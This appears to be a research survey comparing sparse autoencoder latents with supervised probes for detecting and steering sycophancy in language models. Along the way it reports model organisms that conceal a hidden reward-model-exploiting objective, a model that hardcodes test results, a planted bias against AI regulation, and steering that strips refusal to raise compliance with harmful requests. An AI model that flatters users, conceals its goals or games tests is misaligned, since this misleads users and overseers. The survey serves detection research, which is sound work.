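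The texts that most strongly activated one latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, contained denials of having thoughts or feelings, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". When users asked questions such as whether the model was sentient, 87.5% of unsteered replies contained a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction lowered that rate to 34.4% at a strength of +500 and to zero at +1000, although the label suggests that the rate should have stayed high. At +500, the replies read like a philosopher's reflections on the nature of thought, but most of the text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

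A latent with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied as normal. The mismatch between label and effect was also milder. Suppressing the latent reduced disclaimers, as its label suggests, but it also produced the collective "we", which the label doesn't mention.

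Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents and found no further coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to Qwen's text already breaking down at the steering strengths where its style changes, so the screen doesn't establish that such switches are rare. The finding rests on one clear latent and one partly clear one, but it still suggests that a single steering test is weak evidence. The published test of the praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet used only one strength and one direction, so it doesn't show that suppressing the latent would make Claude candid.

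Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen review earlier work that supports the same conclusion. In one study, latents that scored well as descriptions of the input rarely scored well for their effect on the output. Some researchers therefore describe latents by their effect on the model's text, and others use labelled data to choose which latents to steer.

### Choosing a latent and fitting a probe

Although someone must choose the latent, defenders of dictionaries can argue that this leaves much less room for error than fitting a probe. The researcher only picks one latent from a finished dictionary, while a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 adjustable weights.

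The difference is easy to quantify with labels that mean nothing. Take 200 replies and label each by tossing a coin. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and no penalty can almost always separate them perfectly, because 200 points in so many dimensions leave room for a boundary that fits any labelling. Its training accuracy is 100%, and it has learned nothing. Now use $m$ latents instead, each of which simply fires or stays silent on a reply. The chance that any of them reaches an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + t$ on $n$ replies by luck is at most

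$$m\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 16,384 latents and 200 replies, the chance that any latent exceeds 68% accuracy by luck is below 5%. With 34 million latents, that threshold rises only to 73%. A latent with 95% accuracy therefore reflects a real pattern in the data.

This protection depends on having enough examples. Ten coin-flip labels match a given latent's pattern once in 1,024 tries, and a dictionary with millions of latents allows many tries, although most latents are inactive on all ten prompts and drop out. Searches with a handful of prompts therefore rely heavily on a person reading the results. Probes are also less vulnerable than the coin-flip example suggests. A penalty on the weights limits what a probe can fit, and the difference in means involves no fitting beyond taking two averages. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite experiments by Kantamneni and others in which classifiers on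 latents had no advantage over ordinary ones.

The calculation also covers only chance, so it doesn't rule out a confound. A latent for plain agreement gets a perfect score on the 200 prompts where every user is wrong, and it will do so again on another 200 of the same kind. Choosing among 16,384 latents instead of infinitely many directions doesn't help if one of those latents represents agreement.

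## The case for supervised probes

Choosing a sparse autoencoder latent to detect sycophancy takes labelled examples, and the same examples could train a probe directly. Defenders of probes conclude that nobody needs a sparse autoencoder to find sycophancy. Researchers can already define sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise, so they don't need an unsupervised method to discover them. They can write examples in which agreement, correctness and praise vary independently, average the activations for each behaviour, and use the differences between averages as probe directions.

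The resulting detector needs little computation. Scoring one activation from Llama-3.1-8B with a probe takes 4,096 multiplications, while encoding it with a dictionary of 16,384 latents takes about 67 million. Reading a single latent usually takes no more computation than a probe, since it needs only that latent's encoder row, but someone has to train the dictionary first. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no computation.

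### An early probe that penalised all agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside a reward model. This is the network that scores replies during reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which a language model learns to write replies that people prefer. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on the reward model's activations and subtracted its score $S$ from the reward $R$:

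$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S.$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward between replies to the same prompt.

Papadatos and Freedman labelled every agreement with the user as sycophantic in one of their training sets, which had 100 examples about contested opinions in language research. A probe trained only on this set gave any agreement a positive score, so it would also have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round. They therefore added 100 examples in which a user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and they labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. With these and about 200 open-ended examples, the probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out data.

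To test the penalty, the researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, which the user had said they liked or disliked, and kept the comment with the highest reward. Selecting by the ordinary reward made the comments depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting by the penalised reward made them depend less on it. With a second reward model, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. The test measures only the tone of feedback on poems, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also reduces agreement with users who are right. Still, it is encouraging for supervised probes that the researchers could see what the probe had wrongly learned and add examples to correct it.

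### Nine datasets and three behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues designed their study to vary independently whether the user was right, whether the reply agreed and whether it praised the user. They started from nine datasets with about 40,000 prompts and replies in total. The datasets cover arithmetic problems, which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, which of two numbers is larger or smaller, common claims and counterfactual claims, with negated versions of the city and translation sets.

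The praise is worded in many ways, so a detector can't rely on a few adjectives. The data also include phrases that would mislead a detector that just counts positive and negative words, such as "perfectly adequate", which is lukewarm, and "terribly effective", which is strong praise.

A difference-in-means direction was computed for each behaviour against all other replies in each of five instruction-tuned models. The models have 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama and GPT-OSS families.

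A probe's performance depends heavily on which token's activations it uses. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions taken at the end-of-reply token scored an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on common claims. Two tokens earlier, the scores were 0.68 and 0.56. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between the arithmetic and common-claims directions, it was 0.68 at the end of the reply and −0.12 two tokens before. A direction that works on both topics therefore exists only once the reply is complete, at least with this method.

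### One agreement signal that splits in two

The three behaviours become separable at different depths. In Qwen3-30B, praise is separable from about layer 8. In layers 5 to 15, the AUROC for sycophantic and genuine agreement is only 0.6 to 0.8, no better than the 0.83 that a detector of agreement of either kind would score on a balanced grid. Between layers 20 and 30, the AUROC exceeds 0.97.

Vennemeyer and colleagues used directions in Llama-3.3-70B to sort 10,000 sycophantic agreements, 10,000 genuine agreements and 20,000 disagreements. In the early layers, they identified 19,958 of the disagreements correctly but separated the two kinds of agreement with only 53% accuracy, close to chance. In the late layers, that accuracy rose to 93%, which is a good result with the disagreements left out, though less impressive than an AUROC of 0.97.

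They also compared the directions themselves. At each layer, they computed a direction for each behaviour on each of the nine datasets, stacked the nine vectors, and extracted the main axis the datasets had in common. These are the cosines between the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B:

| Layers | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | about 0.99 |
| 20 | about 0.6 |
| 25 | about 0.07 |
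| 35 onwards | moderate rise |

The praise axis stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 at every layer. The same pattern appeared in the other four models and in the individual datasets. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

Directions that differ geometrically might still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added each direction to the activations, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours. Their knowledge filter limited this test because the unsteered models answered nearly every question correctly. The models already agreed with almost no false claims and nearly all the true ones, so steering could only increase sycophantic agreement and reduce genuine agreement.

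The table gives the average change across layers in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour moves by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
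| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

Side effects are small in eight of the nine rows. The exception is praise in Llama, where the side effect of 7.89 points is larger than the effect achieved with the sycophantic-agreement direction in the same model. The praise figures also come from an artificial test, in which the model completed a sentence beginning "you are" and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering.

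Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a single behaviour with some success, which seems to conflict with these results. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference-in-means direction computed from mixed labels overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so steering along it shifts them together. The direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, which captured agreement in general, may be an example.

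They then removed directions instead of adding them. For each behaviour, they took the directions from all the datasets and deleted the part of the activations that lay along them. Deleting a behaviour's own directions reduced its detection to chance, an AUROC of about 0.44 to 0.55. Deleting another behaviour's directions made little difference in the later layers, but in the early layers, deleting the directions for genuine agreement also weakened the detection of sycophantic agreement. Steering remained selective even after they deleted the directions for both untargeted behaviours.

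### Two mechanisms or two shared features?

Different directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement suggest that the language model has a separate mechanism for each, but they don't prove it, because a simpler model without separate mechanisms produces the same geometry.

Suppose the activations have no feature for sycophancy. They have only an agreement direction $a$ and, at right angles to it, a correctness direction $t$. A reply that agrees adds $a$, and one that disagrees subtracts it. A correct reply adds $t$, and an incorrect one subtracts it. Apart from a constant, the four cells of the agreement grid then have these average activations:

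| Cell | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | $a - t$ |
| Genuine agreement | $a + t$ |
| Correct disagreement | $-a + t$ |
| Incorrect disagreement | $-a - t$ |

If the cells are equal in size, the three cells other than sycophantic agreement average $(-a + t)/3$. Subtracting this from $a - t$ gives the direction for sycophantic agreement, and the same steps give the one for genuine agreement:

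$$w_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a - t), \qquad w_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a + t).$$

The cosine between them is

$$\cos(w_{\text{syc}}, w_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}.$$

So the cosine depends only on how strong the correctness signal is relative to the agreement signal. A ratio $|t|/|a|$ of 0.07 gives a cosine of 0.99, a ratio of 0.5 gives 0.6, and a ratio of 0.93 gives 0.07. We would see the reported curve if the model represented agreement early and computed correctness over the next fifteen layers. The cosines are therefore as consistent with two shared features as with two separate mechanisms.

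The other results don't decide between the two accounts either. Along the direction $a - t$, sycophantic agreement always scores highest, and its lead over genuine agreement grows with $t$, so the AUROC should start low and approach 1. Deleting the direction $a + t$ leaves sycophantic agreement on top by a margin of

$$\frac{2|a||t|}{\sqrt{|a|^2 + |t|^2}},$$

which is tiny in the early layers and large in the middle ones. This matches the removal experiment.

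Steering can be selective even if no mechanism is dedicated to genuine agreement, provided the model's answer depends on both features. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model towards agreement and error. When the user is wrong, both pushes favour the user's answer. When the user is right, they oppose each other, and if $a$ and $t$ are equally strong they cancel, leaving genuine agreement unchanged.

This argument needs all four cells, but the study's main text names only three behaviours. The appendix strongly suggests that the study also included the fourth, incorrect disagreement. It gives an example, and the 20,000 disagreements in the Llama counts are consistent with a split of 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect.

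If incorrect disagreement were missing, the direction for sycophantic agreement would be proportional to $a - 2t$ instead of $a - t$. A cosine of 0.07 would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.66, and a ratio of 0.93 would give a cosine of −0.25. More seriously, every incorrect reply would also be sycophantic, so a probe that detected only error could get a perfect score.

A direct test would add the averages for sycophantic agreement and correct disagreement, then compare the result with the sum of the other two averages. With two features that simply add, the two sums are equal. If they match, the model probably has no feature reserved for sycophancy. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because a feature for "the user's claim is false" would also produce one.

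Studies of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, offer some support for shared features. Chen and colleagues replaced the outputs of single heads in Llama-3.1-8B with outputs from a run in which the user stated no opinion. They found a small set of heads, active before the model retrieves its answer, that carry the user's opinion. Probes could decode the user's wrong answer from these heads but could not reliably decode the correct answer. Disabling a few of the heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy.

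*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for heads that respond differently to wrong and right opinions. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads for this contrast were also top heads for telling true statements from false ones. Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness more than opinion. If so, the two studies may have found something like $a$ and $t$ separately. But Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, so they haven't shown that the same heads encode right ones.

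The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants a detector, since $a - t$ works under either account. But it matters when the topic changes, because a probe built from two shared features is only as good as the model's correctness signal on the new topic.

### Replies the model did not choose

The knowledge filter creates a more practical weakness. The filtered models almost never agreed with a false claim on their own, so the sycophantic replies in the data must have been constructed and given to the models to read. The wrong answer is already in the text by the end-of-reply token, so a probe can score well by detecting that the text agrees with the user and contains an error, even if it cannot detect when a model is about to defer.

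Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used answers the models chose themselves. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions, then replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 51.7%. A logistic probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm.

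That number probably overstates the probe's performance. In their example, the model that gives in begins with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and the one that holds firm begins with "I understand your doubt". A probe that reads the reply could tell these apart by the apology. The contrast also leaves out the closest equivalent of genuine agreement, where the model corrects an initially wrong answer after the same objection. These were 11% of all Gemma's cases.

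The accurate probe was also a poor steering tool. Steering Gemma's residual stream along the probe's direction left the rate of abandoned answers at 41.2%, slightly above the original 40.7%. Steering along probe directions in selected attention heads reduced the rate to 34.4% in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only linear methods in the residual stream, and they acknowledge that other methods or locations might reveal a different structure. The evidence suggests that more flexible probes don't help much. Genadi and colleagues found that a small two-layer network detected strong signals in more attention heads than a linear probe did, but its directions steered Gemma less well. Papadatos and Freedman found that single-layer probes generalised better than deeper ones.

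### Harder questions and longer conversations

Vennemeyer and colleagues also used two existing benchmarks in addition to the data they constructed, both with Qwen3-30B. One was the part of SycophancyEval that uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For example, a user might ask what lies beneath Denver Airport and suggest a secret military base. They did not limit these 2,451 items to questions the model could answer correctly, so it may have agreed with some users because it lacked the right answer.

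| Steering | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Against sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Against genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |

This test is the closest to what a developer would want, because it tries to make an already sycophantic model less sycophantic. The direction was selective but weak. At a strength of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiments, it removed only about 9% of the agreement with false claims. The study gives a selectivity of 4.5, which is the 4.5-point drop in that agreement divided by the one-point minimum for side effects. But agreement with true claims had little room to fall. It fell by about 3% of its starting level, so the ratio of the relative drops is nearer to three.

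In the other benchmark, SYCON-Bench, users press a false assumption over several turns. The directions used here were new ones from labelled SYCON-Bench replies, so the test doesn't show that the arithmetic or factual directions carry over. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a five-turn scale, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. The first effect is thirteen times as large as the second, but still small. The effects on how often the model changed its position were closer, with increases of 0.14 for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 for the genuine one.

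### Knowing which concepts to label

The case for supervised probes depends on researchers knowing what to label. "Sycophantic agreement" may be too broad a label, and how far it divides into narrower categories seems to depend on the model.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares deference on questions of fact with deference on matters of opinion. In both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the same kind of deference scored an AUROC above 0.90. When probes were tested on the other kind, AUROC fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. Training on both kinds can fix this if the researcher knows that both exist. In Gemma, a probe trained on both scored 0.98 on factual cases, the same as a probe trained only on those cases.

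Which opinion heads matter most also depends on how the user applies pressure. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, eight of the top ten stayed the same when the user described an answer without naming it, or raised it only after the model had replied. Only four stayed the same when the user expressed doubt without suggesting another answer. Several of the other heads carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A probe trained on "I believe the answer is B" could therefore miss cases where a model changes its correct answer after being asked "Are you sure?"

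### Measuring praise in ordinary answers

In 2025, Vennemeyer and colleagues could test their praise direction only on constructed compliments because there was no natural benchmark for praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with 13,200 combinations of a user, a contribution and a prompt. They cover arithmetic, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and two kinds of empty but profound-sounding statement.

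The benchmark defines excessive praise as praise beyond what the contribution deserves. Write $V$ for the quality of the contribution and $E$ for the quality expected of that user, both between 0 and 1. The deserved praise $W$ and the excess $X$ are

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big), \qquad X = \max(0,\; P - W),$$

where $P$ is the amount of praise in the answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A correct sum has $V = 1$. For a five-year-old with an expected score of 0.2, $V - E$ is 0.8 and warm praise is in order. For a mathematics professor with an expected score of 1, it is 0, and the same words are flattery. The benchmark scores praise of the person, the effort and the result separately, then combines the three.

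Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the constants to their own judgements of answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On held-out answers, the score predicted those judgements with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.851 for the amount of praise alone and 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as judge. Its AUROC was 0.843 for the judgements of two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the scoring method, so the score reflects more than the researchers' own taste.

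Researchers found excessive praise in 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3-30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of it concerned moral reasoning and other matters of interpretation. Claude overpraised 41.9% of the moral arguments but only 0.3% of the chemistry answers.

These results show two gaps in the evidence for the praise direction. Most of the excessive praise was for the user's answer, such as calling an ordinary argument unusually nuanced, whereas the 2025 steering test measured adjectives after "you are". A direction that controls "you are brilliant" may have little effect on "this is a remarkably subtle point". The earlier data also had no deserved praise, so a probe could succeed by detecting any strong compliment.

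The new benchmark supplies examples of both deserved and excessive praise, but it scores text, not activations. A probe test would check whether the model's activations distinguish the two when the wording is equally warm. The models' behaviour gives little reason to assume that they do. From the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, the praise that GPT-5.4's users deserved rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise it gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The model may still represent the quality of the contribution and the user's expertise without using them to adjust its praise, in which case a probe could detect the mismatch.

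## The case for discovering with dictionaries and measuring with probes

To train a probe for excessive praise, researchers must first notice the behavior, define it and label examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without these steps, but it may add little for a researcher who already has the labels. Some researchers conclude that the two tools have largely different uses, since an SAE's dictionary of features can suggest concepts nobody knew to label, while a probe measures a concept that has already been identified.

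### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) uses this distinction to explain why the evidence on SAEs looks contradictory. Two large evaluations had found SAEs worse than simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. Other groups kept reporting successes. The paper attributes the failures to tasks where the concept is an input, meaning the researcher names a concept and uses the tool to find or amplify it. It attributes the successes to tasks where the concept is an output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

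"Unknown" has a narrow meaning here. A researcher may understand surprise perfectly well without knowing that surprise predicts clicks.

The headline example comes from a method that trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. The researcher picks the latents that best predict clicks and has a language model describe each one as a hypothesis. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short word sequences or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

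A latent can help researchers discover a concept even if it is too unreliable to detect that concept. Suppose a latent fires on 120 of 200 sycophantic replies and on 10 of 200 others. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a search through 16,384 latents, so the latent is an excellent lead. But as a detector it misses 80 sycophantic replies, and its AUROC is only 0.775 if we count it as on or off. A researcher can read the texts, name the concept, and label all 400 replies for it, after which the latent is no longer needed.

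Peng and colleagues recommend labelling the data directly and don't mention training a probe on the labels. A probe is a natural next step when the text alone doesn't reveal the property, such as when a model agrees with a false claim on a question the reader can't answer.

Peng and colleagues treat sycophancy as a known concept, since their examples of acting on known concepts include making a model more sycophantic. A dictionary might still be useful, because a known concept can have unknown varieties. In Llama-3.1-8B, deference on facts and deference on opinions have partly different directions, which researchers found only because they had thought to label the two separately. A dictionary might suggest divisions that nobody has thought of. It might also help trace where sycophancy comes from. Peng and colleagues cite work that used latents to find which properties of replies human raters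 prefer, and that found unexpectedly high ratings for toxic replies. The same method could show which forms of agreement raters reward.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested discovery with an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The objective was a form of sycophancy towards reward models instead of users. The model was trained on synthetic documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and it learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

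*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for the same kind of investigation, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams could use several methods, so this count doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. The original model also revealed information about the biases without SAEs. When auditors had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of the samples contained such information.

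Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can replay it from the same starting point. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic study from July 2025, gave an agent chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The study describes both the interpretability tools and the data search as key to winning. The success rates are less representative because the developers had also used this game to improve the agent.

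One of its transcripts shows the proposed division of labour well. The agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then tested it with an ordinary request for travel advice about Switzerland. The model told it to pack bottled water.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B for outside researchers. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Their version was less likely to reveal its secret, and the third-person trick essentially stopped working. They then ran a public SAE, trained on the ordinary Llama model, and looked at the 20 latents most active at the token that opens the assistant's turn. One fired wherever the model exploited a bias, including on needless decimal places, film recommendations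 and reminders to vote, and also fired on the synthetic documents about the biases.

Defenders of dictionaries hope for this kind of result, a single internal signal that connects behaviours with no obvious link. But the same latent in the ordinary Llama model fires mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms, so its usual description would have been a poor clue. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had no auditing team to test it with and are unsure whether it would have helped one.

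A later independent analysis of this model compared 3,573 pairs of replies, one concealing the objective and the other confessing it. After correcting for the number of latents tested, it reported that 43 of 65,536 latents separated the two groups. Some fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", others on compliments to the user's question followed by a change of subject. The second pattern suggests that praise can serve evasion. But anyone reading the replies side by side could have noticed both patterns, and a latent that separates the groups may respond to wording rather than concealment. The statistics also need checking, because one of the five latents listed as significant misses the stated threshold.

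### Taking a supervised direction apart

The two tools can also work in the opposite order. A researcher computes a direction from labelled examples, then uses a dictionary to find out what went into it. If $w$ is the direction and $d_i$ are the decoder directions of the latents, the aim is to write

$$w \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

with only a few non-zero coefficients $c_i$.

The 2024 post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried this on the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. Its sycophancy vector came from the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. Three latents approximately reconstructed the vector, but none of them looks like deference. One fires on answers, including some wrong ones, another fires on repeated phrases, and the third fires just after a multiple-choice answer.

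When a user proposed that everyone should eat candy for every meal, the unsteered model's reply disagreed. Steering with the original vector produced a reply that agreed and claimed that candy at every meal follows good dietary practice. With the three-latent reconstruction at the same strength, both published samples began "Yes, I agree" but went on to say that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea. The reconstruction kept the wording of agreement but lost most of the endorsement. This suggests that the original vector contained both, though the evidence is only a few samples.

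The post also reports "truthful" latents within the sycophancy vector. For each question in the academic exam MMLU, the researchers attached each of the four possible answers in turn and checked which one activated the repeated-phrase latent most strongly. It was the correct answer 56.1% of the time, while Phi's own accuracy on the exam was 68.8%. The post also describes the 56.1% as accuracy at judging single answers correct or incorrect, so it's unclear which baseline applies. Choosing randomly among four answers would score 25%, which would make the result look strong. When judging single answers, a coin toss would score 50%, and calling every answer incorrect would score 75%. We therefore can't say how closely the latent tracks truth.

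It is also odd that a latent for correct answers helps rebuild a vector for sycophancy. Perhaps the latent responds to answers that fit the preceding text, which could be true or suggested by the user. The result did not carry over to TruthfulQA, and the researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced sycophancy steering in Gemma or Gemma 2. So the study gives some evidence that one vector in one model mixed sycophancy with the format of its training questions.

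A general dictionary may simply lack the right pieces for such a vector. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, therefore train a small SAE on the differences themselves, a method they call Steering Vector Dissection:

1. They record activations for every token of the positive and negative replies.
2. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one and subtract, which gives thousands of small steering vectors.
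3. They train an SAE with only 16 latents on these vectors, with about four active at a time. Its decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is a sum of latent directions with coefficients that are never negative.
4. They steer with each latent, have a language model describe the effect, and discard latents that are irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant.

Earlier work, including *Persona Vectors* (2025), had steered models towards sycophancy with difference-in-means vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested their method on medical text and on unsafe replies, so its bearing on sycophancy is indirect. The unsafe case is still instructive. The vector pointing from safe to unsafe replies contained latents for hacking, explosives and grooming, but also latents for refusing the request or calling it illegal. In other words, part of the "unsafe" vector pushed the model towards refusal.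 Hiramatsu and colleagues removed that part and measured how far each model complied with harmful requests, where a higher score means more compliance:

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

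The effect is large in one case, modest in two and negligible in the last. Still, the first row is good evidence that a difference in means can contain a component that works against the behaviour it is meant to produce. A sycophancy vector could have the same problem. If a model reading a sycophantic reply also represents that the user needs correcting, the vector may partly push towards correction.

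Hiramatsu and colleagues also looked for such ingredients with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that extracts the main directions along which a set of vectors extends. With 16 components, its directions steered about as consistently as the SAE's. The SAE did better at removing refusal (0.352 against 0.107 in the first row) and gave finer concepts as it grew. Hiramatsu and colleagues also warn that the SAE's decomposition isn't unique, since it depends on the random starting point, the sample and the number of latents.

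A dictionary can list the components of a sycophantic agreement direction, but deciding which ones belong takes a definition and a grid of labelled examples. For example, the direction might be $a - t + p$, where $a$ is agreement, $t$ is correctness, $p$ is praise picked up from the examples, and all three are orthogonal. Removing $p$ clearly improves the direction. Removing $a$ because agreement alone is harmless would leave $-t + p$, which no longer separates sycophantic agreement from incorrect disagreement.

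### Could a reader have found it?

Sceptics point out that a discovery made with an SAE is impressive only if an easier method would have missed it. Reading transcripts is the obvious comparison, but researchers often leave it out.

The *AuditBench* benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including deferring to users who are wrong and flattering users. An investigating agent chats with the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the figure to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. For deference to users, chat alone succeeded in 17 of 64 runs, and summaries of long automated conversations raised this to 41.

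Supervised directions gave mixed results in this open-ended search. Steering the models with an honesty vector reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. But another steering vector, computed by contrasting reply openings that draw out confessions with ordinary ones, was among the best tools that use a model's internals. It beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This counts against reserving dictionaries for discovery and supervised directions for measurement, because a direction built from labelled examples sometimes helped to find an unknown behaviour, while the dictionary seldom did.

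The set-up may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. The tool showed latents from 50 generic prompts, and a latent for deference is unlikely to fire unless a user is wrong. The agent also failed to follow up on good leads. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When the SAE did help, other tools helped more. It raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while two of the text-based tools raised it to 15.

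Clustering language-model descriptions is another simple alternative to SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding unknown differences between pairs of models from their replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model described how each pair of replies differed, and the researchers clustered the descriptions. In the other, they ran the replies through an SAE on a separate "reader" model and selected the latents whose frequency differed most. The two sets of findings were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the SAE findings were more literal. For a new version of Gemini, the language-model method found more tables, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. This suggests that a better-designed language-model method may close the gap on headlines, where SAEs beat prompting.

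Neither method found that one model had been secretly trained to assume its user was a woman. The model hardly ever expressed the assumption in its replies, and both methods used only replies. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Defenders of dictionaries can build on this, because methods that use only replies should work best when the replies reveal the bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, among models with planted medical biases, the more readily a model stated its bias, the better an auditor did without internal tools, with a correlation of 0.79. Models rarely say that they are deferring to a user, so internal evidence could matter more for detecting sycophancy.

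The strongest evidence against that reply comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to see which edits changed them. An agent then had to predict the effect of an edit. Its predictions were no better with SAE latents, or with either of two other tools that read activations, than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Planted behaviours are easier for such tools because training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation.

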